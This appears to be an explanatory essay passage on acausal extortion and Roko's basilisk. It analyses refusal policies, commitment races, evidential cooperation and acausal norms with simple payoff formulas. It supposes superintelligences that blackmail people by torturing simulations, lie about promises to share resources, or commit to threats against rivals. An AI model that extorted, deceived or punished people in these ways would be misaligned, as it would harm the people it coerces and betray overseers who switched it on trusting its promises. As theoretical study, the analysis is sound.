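Yudkowsky does not favour flat refusal in every kind of conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A causal decision theorist would accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

*ultimatum game*, an article on logical decision theory, describes Yudkowsky's informal alternative. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair accepts a lower offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making it. If the responder always accepted lower offers, the proposer would have a reason to make them. But if the responder always rejected them, two people who disagreed only about whether the fair share was $5 or $4.99 could both get nothing.

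If the proposer demands $6 and offers $4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would get 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. At 83%, the proposer gets $4.98 and the responder gets 0.83 × $4 = $3.32. Larger demands get lower probabilities:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, about |
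|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

Nobody has derived this rule from a formal decision theory, but its advantage over flat refusal is that two people who honestly disagree about what is fair will still usually make a deal.

To use the rule, though, the responder has to know what the proposer would get, which is easy when they are dividing $10. For a threat, let *G* again be the threatener's gain from compliance and *c* its loss from punishing, and suppose it gets zero if it leaves the target alone. If the target gives in with probability *a*, the threatener gets *aG* − (1 − *a*)*c* on average, so it expects to lose by making the threat if *a* is below *c*/(*G* + *c*). The target can safely give in slightly less than 1% of the time if *G* is 100 and *c* is 1, and almost 91% of the time if *G* is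 1 and *c* is 10.

A present agent doesn't know *G* or *c* for a superintelligence, since both depend on what it values. If the superintelligence is bluffing, it loses nothing when the agent refuses and gains from any chance that the agent will give in. Always refusing is the only response that makes threats unprofitable whatever *G* and *c* are, as long as the superintelligence doesn't enjoy punishing people. But if a threatener of the second kind makes a threat by mistake and means it, someone who always refuses will certainly suffer, whereas someone who gives in 90% of the time probably won't.

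People's ordinary refusals also depend on what they know about the other side. *ultimatum game* reports that people accepted $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases and $2 in 27%. They accepted $2 far more often when they knew that the experimenters had forbidden the proposer to offer more. They seem to have responded to the proposer's options as well as to the amount.

### Threats that never arrive

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considers situations in which ignorance or even irrationality helps a bargainer. A threat can't influence someone who never receives it or can't understand it. Schelling observes that patients in mental hospitals might benefit from making themselves unable to hear or understand, because the staff's threats of punishment would then be useless.

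Derek Parfit used Schelling's book in a story about a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so no threat can make him open it, and the robber can only leave. This works because the robber can see that the man has gone mad. If the man had been just as mad but looked normal, the robber might have carried out his threat.

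Ignorance likewise protects people only if the threatener knows about it. In the mechanical blackmail case, a victim who never opened their post would lose $1,000,000 unless the blackmailer had predicted this. A present agent who relies on ignorance must therefore assume that the superintelligence can tell who understood its threat and won't target those who didn't. A refusal policy requires a similar assumption. The agent no longer has to guess what the superintelligence values, but must trust it to judge people accurately. That is reasonable to expect of a superintelligence, though an early or careless one might lack the records it needs.

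In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky also told readers, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through on the blackmail.

People who have already read Roko's argument can still follow this advice, even though they can't unlearn the argument, because Yudkowsky recommended ignorance of the details, not of the general idea. They know roughly as much about any particular superintelligence as they did before reading it, and Yudkowsky doubted that even he knew enough to be at risk. They only have to stop trying to find out more.

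In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, gives a simpler reason to stop thinking about acausal extortion. If the danger is real, thinking about it makes things worse, and if it isn't, thinking about it wastes time. This leaves out the possibility that thinking might reveal a good defence. A refusal policy might be one, and people have to think about threats at least briefly to adopt it. But because the policy is the same for every threatener, they don't need to study any of them in detail.

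### Is knowing about it the real danger?

The LessWrong user who worried about an alien in control of a superintelligence called the concept of acausal extortion "the real basilisk". The user thought an alien would have no reason to threaten people who had never heard of acausal extortion, so understanding how it works could itself put someone at risk, whatever the alien demanded.

Understanding is a precondition for this kind of threat, but it isn't enough, because the alien gains nothing from someone who understands the threat and ignores it. A bank clerk who knows how armed robbery works is no more attractive to robbers than one who doesn't, if neither can open the safe. If awareness did increase the risk regardless of what people did afterwards, that would be a reason not to spread the idea, but it would give those who already knew about it no reason to comply.

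Complying may make matters worse. A person who would give up 10 units to satisfy any vengeful agent they could imagine would give up 10,000 units to satisfy a thousand of them. Any agent that could predict this would have a motive to threaten that person. In the January 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that acausal extortion fails because it works only on people who spend a lot of time thinking about who might want to extort them and then put a lot of resources into helping, which few people will volunteer to do. The participant admitted that someone neurotically determined to be a target might still be vulnerable.

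The user with the alien also considered refusing, but doubted that any human could commit to it completely. Under the many-worlds interpretation, some of the user's countless copies would give in, and the alien might profit from them.

By the formula for *a*, if *G* is 10 and *c* is 1, the alien benefits from its threat only if more than 9% of the copies give in. If *G* is 100 and *c* is still 1, slightly less than 1% is enough, so a person who is 99% reliable would not be quite reliable enough. The worry therefore has some force when *c* is very small compared with *G*. But even then the alien would do better by bluffing, unless the copies who give in can tell that it is serious.

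Refusing an acausal threat is also much easier than refusing a robber, because there is no gun and no deadline. Most people who hear Roko's argument refuse by going on with their lives, so their policy of refusing doesn't depend on unusual willpower.

### What if the superintelligence committed first?

A refusal policy could fail if the future agent has already committed to punishing people who refuse. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares this kind of conflict to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then swerve or die, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

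Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, and may do so before thinking carefully. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. They define bullying by slightly different theories of fair bargaining, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they fight an all-out war.

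Which agent commits "first" depends on whether one learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on the date. A superintelligence built in 2060 could therefore commit first relative to a person in 2026, if that person worked out its commitment before deciding how to respond. Someone who decides to ignore threats before thinking about any particular superintelligence can't lose in this way. So not thinking about distant threateners and refusing to obey them support each other.

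A superintelligence can use the same trick. Without first considering how many people would refuse, it could commit to punishing everyone who does. If the person and the superintelligence both do this, the person suffers and the superintelligence wastes its resources. The logic of commitment doesn't guarantee that the threatener will be the one to back down. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds many of the usual arguments for this overconfident.

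Kokotajlo assumes that when an agent bargains acausally, many others are observing its thoughts, so it can't bluff. Nobody today can observe a future superintelligence's thoughts, so it would gain nothing from people alive now by committing to carry out a threat. It could still commit carelessly, or as part of a general rule meant for rivals who can read its code. A person with a refusal policy has no defence against that, but someone who complied might have no defence either, since a rival superintelligence could be just as careless.

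Humans may benefit from being bad at commitment. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updateless reasoning he resolved to follow it, and he is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to carry out an equally foolish threat. A person who adopts a refusal policy can still abandon it given good evidence that it was a mistake.

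### Why more analysis may not help

Raemon wrote in 2023 that about once a month LessWrong's moderators saw a new user who was frightened of Roko's argument or something like it. Other users often explained why the newcomers were safe, but the newcomers then asked about a special case the explanation didn't cover. In Raemon's experience, no explanation really satisfied them, and they seemed caught in a loop of worrying that led to more worrying.

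Something similar happened when Raemon quoted Critch's view that short arguments could replace simulations, hoping to give anxious people something more interesting to think about. A reader who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months commented on the post that this made the whole idea "a bit more scary".

This evidence is weak because people reassured by an explanation have little reason to write to a moderator, so Raemon would mostly hear from those who weren't. Raemon also admitted never having seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and so not knowing what works. The post suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and, for people who can't stop thinking about the subject, a therapist. Raemon guessed that depression or anxiety serious enough for medical treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. Another reader objected that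 telling people to move on fails to take the question seriously, but agreed that it is often the right thing to do.

A policy of refusal may handle new variants of the threat better than a detailed rebuttal does. Each variant changes the threatener, the demand or the punishment, and a rebuttal has to address every change. Someone who has decided to ignore all such threats can give the same answer each time.

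## Whether promised rewards and trade survive the same uncertainty

A person can ignore a promised reward as easily as a threat, but loses something if the promise is genuine. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky told readers to ignore acausal blackmail, but to leave any acausal trade worth making to a friendly superintelligence. A person can ignore blackmail without knowing what the blackmailer values, but to accept a trade they have to know what the other side wants and whether it will keep its side of the deal, so ignorance might make promises even less effective than threats.

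### When keeping a promise pays

Schelling pointed out that people have to carry out a threat when it fails, but a promise when it succeeds. A parent who offers a child £10 to tidy a bedroom pays only if the child tidies it. A parent who threatens to cancel a birthday party has to cancel it only if the child doesn't tidy.

The condition for keeping an acausal promise is therefore slightly different from the condition for carrying out a threat. Let *G* again be the future agent's gain from compliance, *p₁* and *p₀* the chances that a person complies with an honest agent and with a liar, and *c* now the cost of the reward. An honest agent gets *p₁*(*G* − *c*) on average and a liar gets *p₀G*, so honesty pays only if

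(*p₁* − *p₀*)*G* > *p₁c*.

With *G* = 100, *c* = 1, *p₀* = 0.10 and *p₁* = 0.11, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.11. For a threat with the same numbers, the right side was 0.89. The right side is smaller for a promise because the agent has to reward only 11 people in every 100, while an agent that made a threat would have to punish the other 89.

This advantage disappears when most people comply. The table shows how many percentage points *p₁* must exceed *p₀* by, with *G* and *c* still at 100 and 1:

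| *p₀* | For a promise | For a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Very few people have changed their lives because of Roko's argument, so a superintelligence that wanted to influence people today would need fewer resources to keep promises to those who helped than to carry out threats against those who didn't. However, a reward must always take fewer resources than the help is worth, while a punishment can take more because the superintelligence never has to inflict it if everyone complies.

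Yudkowsky's argument about bluffing applies to promises too. If people can't tell an honest superintelligence from a liar, *p₁* equals *p₀*, and lying is better for the AI however small the reward. Suppose some engineers think an AI is 30% likely to keep a promise to give humanity a tenth of the universe. The promise is worth 3% of the universe on average, which may sound better than nothing, so they switch the AI on. They would have switched on a lying AI for the same reason, and it would have kept the promised tenth for itself.

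The one real difference between trade and threats is that someone who hopes for a fair trade has a reason to help make the offer credible, and might, for example, fund research on how to read an AI's intentions, while the target of a threat has no reason to help make it credible. The two sides of a trade are therefore more likely to end up with the knowledge they need, though nobody has it today.

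A benevolent superintelligence would have little reason to reward only the people who had helped it. Its promises might seem easier to trust, since it would enjoy making people happy and would lose nothing by doing so, but it would also enjoy rewarding people who had done nothing for it. To give anyone an incentive, it would have to withhold happiness from everyone else, which would be bad by its own values, for the sake of choices that people made decades earlier.

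An unclear demand also weakens a promise about as much as it weakens a threat. If 75 hopeful people guessed as badly as the frightened people in the earlier example, 40 would help and 35 would hinder. The agent would give 40 rewards for a net gain of 5 units, which is worthwhile only if each reward uses less than an eighth of a unit. A thumbtack maximiser can also offer a rival reward to people who don't help the paperclip maximiser. So a promise from one particular superintelligence is little easier to act on than its threat.

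### Cooperating with strangers who think alike

Another approach does not rely on any particular agent. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without consulting each other. Answering C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $38 if all twenty answer C, but only $5 if all answer D. In the letter, Hofstadter also tells the players that he chose them because they reason similarly about strange problems like this one.

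Each player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But as with the psychological twins, a player who answers C has evidence that the others will too. If that evidence raises the probability that each of the other 19 chooses C by δ, answering C is worth an expected 19 × $2 × δ from their choices. This exceeds the $5 given up if δ is more than about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, δ would need to be only about 2.5 in a million.

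Oesterheld applies this reasoning to agents in parts of the universe too distant to affect one another, an idea now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He thinks we probably live in a universe or multiverse with enormously many agents, some of whom think about such problems much as people here do. If so, even a weak correlation with each of them could matter more than anything a person can directly cause.

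In his example, a person cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it. They can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to them, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Another agent, who cares only about art, lives in a distant world full of art and misery and could easily relieve the misery. If the first person builds the society, that is evidence that agents like the second will relieve suffering, and both value systems do better.

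This arrangement involves no promises, because nobody ever learns what the others did, so agents don't need to tell honest agents from liars. But the cooperation depends on a decision theory that many philosophers reject, and a causal decision theorist would answer D. The person who cooperates also gets only evidence that distant suffering is lower than it would otherwise have been, which is no use to someone who cares only about their own future.

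It is also much less useful for dealing with one superintelligence on Earth. Oesterheld doubts that this kind of reasoning matters much between people here, partly because there are so few of them compared with the population of a multiverse. A single future agent would be like a single other player in Hofstadter's game. That player's C can add at most $2, so giving up $5 for it would be a mistake even if the two always chose alike.

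### Serving the average

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators should act on the same goal, a weighted sum of everyone's values. A person can estimate how common various values are and do what helps the group most on average, without knowing who any particular partner is.

Suppose that 1% of distant cooperators would value a monument to one religious tradition at 20 units each, while 60% would value a reduction in suffering at 2 units each. The monument is worth an average of 0.2 units per cooperator and the reduction in suffering is worth 1.2. If only 20% actually cared about suffering, reducing it would still be worth 0.4, twice as much as the monument, so an estimate three times too high would not change the better choice. In the earlier threat example, a 10% error in the probability of a rival punisher removed the whole benefit of obeying.

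This robustness depends mostly on assuming that nobody would mind the reduction in suffering. Oesterheld notes that Marxism, Islam and the United States all have many admirers and many opponents, so promoting one of them might be worth nothing to the group as a whole. He recommends concentrating on concerns that many agents probably share, such as welfare, justice and freedom. The demands of vengeful superintelligences are more like the divisive causes, since helping one AI to exist usually makes its rivals less likely to exist.

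We can't benefit some agents. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who think a great deal about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs and can't exist under our laws of physics. He also describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. They have nothing to gain from cooperating, because any steel one uses for the other's goal is no longer available for their own.

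Doubts about one's partners reduce the gains even when cooperation is possible. Later formal work that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists in its *Overview* treats the problem as bargaining with incomplete information, in which agents are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by helping, and a suitable partner who decides as they do would give them 3. If they are certain that such a partner exists, helping gains them 2 units. At 50% confidence the expected gain is 0.5, and below one-third it becomes a loss. The center says that evidential cooperation is not currently one of its research priorities.

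### Estimating distant values from one planet

Oesterheld claims only that people can get "at least weak evidence" about what distant cooperators value. He suggests two ways to look for it.

One approach is to study people, particularly those who find this sort of cooperation convincing. Few people do, so he turns to research on what humans in general want for societies far from their own. The psychologist Paul Bain and his colleagues asked people to imagine life in 2050 if, for example, governments had limited climate change or legalised marijuana. People supported a change today if they thought it would make future society more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty or technology affected their support much less consistently.

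If aliens are similar, they may care more about whether people here are kind than about how rich they are. Oesterheld warns against relying on this. The participants might have used kindness as a sign of general welfare, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate. People might also feel differently about aliens than about their own descendants.

The other approach is to study the processes that give agents their values. On conventional views of physics, almost all the agents in the multiverse either evolved or descend from ones that did. Evolution often selects for returning favours, so concern for others who can reciprocate may be widespread. But many distant cooperators could be artificial superintelligences. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create one eventually, and says its values may differ from theirs because programming an AI to pursue its creators'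 goals might be difficult.

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are *fragile*, meaning that a small omission could make a future almost worthless. For example, an AI that understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If the values of distant agents are equally fragile, acting on even a good estimate of them could help nobody.

Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates this, since a monotonous but happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. He adds that the danger depends on how values are distributed. If they form small clusters with empty space between them, a near miss would produce something no one wants. If they fill one compact region, a guess that missed its intended beneficiaries would probably suit some others. Someone who wants to help the group doesn't need to know which members they have helped,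 but someone trying to satisfy a particular threatener doesn't succeed by pleasing a different one.

Oesterheld also considers the objection that people know too little about distant values to act on anything except their own. He replies that people don't know how common their own values are either. People on Earth disagree a lot, so nobody should assume that their own outlook is the usual one across the multiverse. This is a good reply to anyone who treats their own values as a safe default, but it doesn't show that the range of values elsewhere resembles the range on Earth.

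Averaging over a huge number of agents doesn't remove that uncertainty. An insurer can predict the claims of a million drivers because it has records of earlier accidents. Without any records, its estimate could be badly wrong, and adding customers wouldn't correct it. Everything people know about the values of intelligent beings comes from one planet, whose inhabitants share ancestors, a climate and several thousand years of contact. If Earth is unusual, every estimate based on it will be wrong in the same direction.

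### Whether trade needs less knowledge than a threat

A person who hopes for a reward from one particular superintelligence has to know almost everything that a person threatened by it would. It is therefore wrong to say that promises need less knowledge than threats, though trade is often said to need only a rough idea of what many agents want, while a threat needs precise knowledge of one agent. That distinction is mostly right when it compares evidential cooperation with Roko's argument.

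A defender of Roko's argument could also try averaging, by asking what most vengeful superintelligences would demand. This would run into the earlier difficulties with treating unfriendly AIs as a bloc, because averaging works when many agents want compatible things, and pleasing one punisher gives another a grievance.

Being wrong about trade also has different consequences from being wrong about threats. A person who supports tolerance and fair dealing for the sake of distant agents, and is wrong about them, has still done something their neighbours probably appreciate. Someone who gives up a career to placate an imaginary punisher may gain nothing, and has become the sort of person a threatener could benefit from targeting.

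Cooperators can also postpone most of their work. Oesterheld's main practical suggestions include learning more about distant values and making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason well about cooperation. Both can be useful before anyone knows what the other agents want, provided that somebody eventually finds out. Roko's donors could not wait, because they had to give money before the superintelligence existed, and no later discovery could make up for a missed payment.

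Evidential cooperation therefore offers rather modest advice for the present. Oesterheld recommends moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation between people, which most readers already had reasons to support. His theory might change how much weight they give these things, but only if they accept its decision theory and think their choices are correlated with those of a great many others.

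### Norms that anyone could work out

Critch takes the idea of averaging further, in an argument that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. He thinks it would be more efficient for a civilisation to produce something that many others value, and have all of them reward it, than to bargain with distant partners one by one. He also thinks *norms*, general rules about how agents should behave, would be more important than any trade. A civilisation could help to choose these norms, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

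Critch calls this *acausal normalcy*. If a rule is simple and most agents could accept it, each can expect the others to have thought of it, and that expectation is a further reason to adopt it. A civilisation could therefore work out such a rule without knowing any particular agent's wishes. Critch considers respect for boundaries a promising candidate. On Earth this includes asking permission before entering someone's home, and in space it might include asking before landing on another civilisation's planet. He compares the search for these norms to moral philosophy, which humanity has long practised.

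Agents who reason about what others will conclude by reasoning about them might seem to need an endless series of steps. Critch's answer is a result in logic called Payor's lemma, which is simpler than the theorem behind FairBot's cooperation. Let *x* be the statement "everyone follows the norm". Suppose that everyone will follow it if they can prove that "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The argument then goes as follows:

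1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" is also true.
2. So anyone with a proof of *x* could turn it into a proof of that longer statement.
3. Such a proof would lead everyone to follow the norm, which makes *x* true. So if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of the longer statement.
5. Everyone therefore follows the norm.

The argument is valid, but it works for any *x*. If the norm were "punish everyone who did not help to create you", and every agent had the matching disposition, the same five steps would establish it. Payor's lemma explains how a norm could sustain itself among agents who never meet, but it gives no reason to expect a kind norm rather than a cruel one.

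Critch expects kind norms because more agents could agree to them. That is plausible among agents who each have something to lose. An agent that expects to do the extorting would favor a rule that permits extortion, but few agents can be confident of always being the stronger side.

Bostrom has made the related suggestion that there may be a *cosmic host*, one or more very powerful agents whose preferences or agreements set norms for the rest of the cosmos. Humanity might then have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. If he is right, someone trying to predict a superintelligence could consider what the host wants as well as what the superintelligence's builders intend, but they would still have to guess what the host wants.

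### Who the norms would protect

A norm that protects superintelligences from each other may not protect people. For example, humans have strong rules against entering each other's homes without permission, but they don't ask chickens for consent before entering a henhouse. Raemon compares humanity in an acausal society to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, and doubts that humans can take part in it yet.

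Respect for boundaries could make things worse for a superintelligence's victims. If each agent may do as it likes inside its own territory, an AI that tortures simulated people on its own computers breaks no rule, and its neighbours might think it wrong to interfere. A better rule would protect the simulated people's boundaries too. Whether powerful agents would adopt that rule depends on how many of them care about simulated people, which is also uncertain because we don't know their values.

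The members of this society are also unknown. If most civilisations lose control of the AIs they build, many members will be superintelligences that nobody intended. They could still agree on norms, since even a paperclip maximiser has resources to protect. But those norms might deal mainly with property, or with something nobody on Earth has thought of. Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey good norms automatically, so even on his view a present agent cannot count on such norms for protection.

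Greater knowledge would not necessarily help either. One reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* worried about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not its builders manage to align it. Two AIs that can inspect each other's code could make both credible promises and credible threats, because each would know whether the other was honest.

Threats might even require fewer resources than promises in those conditions. If everyone complies with an agent that means what it says and nobody complies with a liar, then *p₁* is 1 and *p₀* is 0. An agent that makes promises then gives up *c* every time, while one that makes threats gives up nothing, because there is never anyone to punish. The best protection would be for each AI to have a policy of refusing threats that the others can see, which would make *p₁* zero for threats and still allow mutually beneficial trades. The AIs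 would still have to agree on which offers count as threats.

People could be affected by acausal threats without ever having thought about them. A hostile AI might threaten to torture simulated humans in order to influence a friendly AI that cares about them. Nobody alive today could prevent the torture by complying, because only the friendly AI could provide what the hostile one demanded. The reader who raised this worry thought that fully understanding it would require solving philosophical problems that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.
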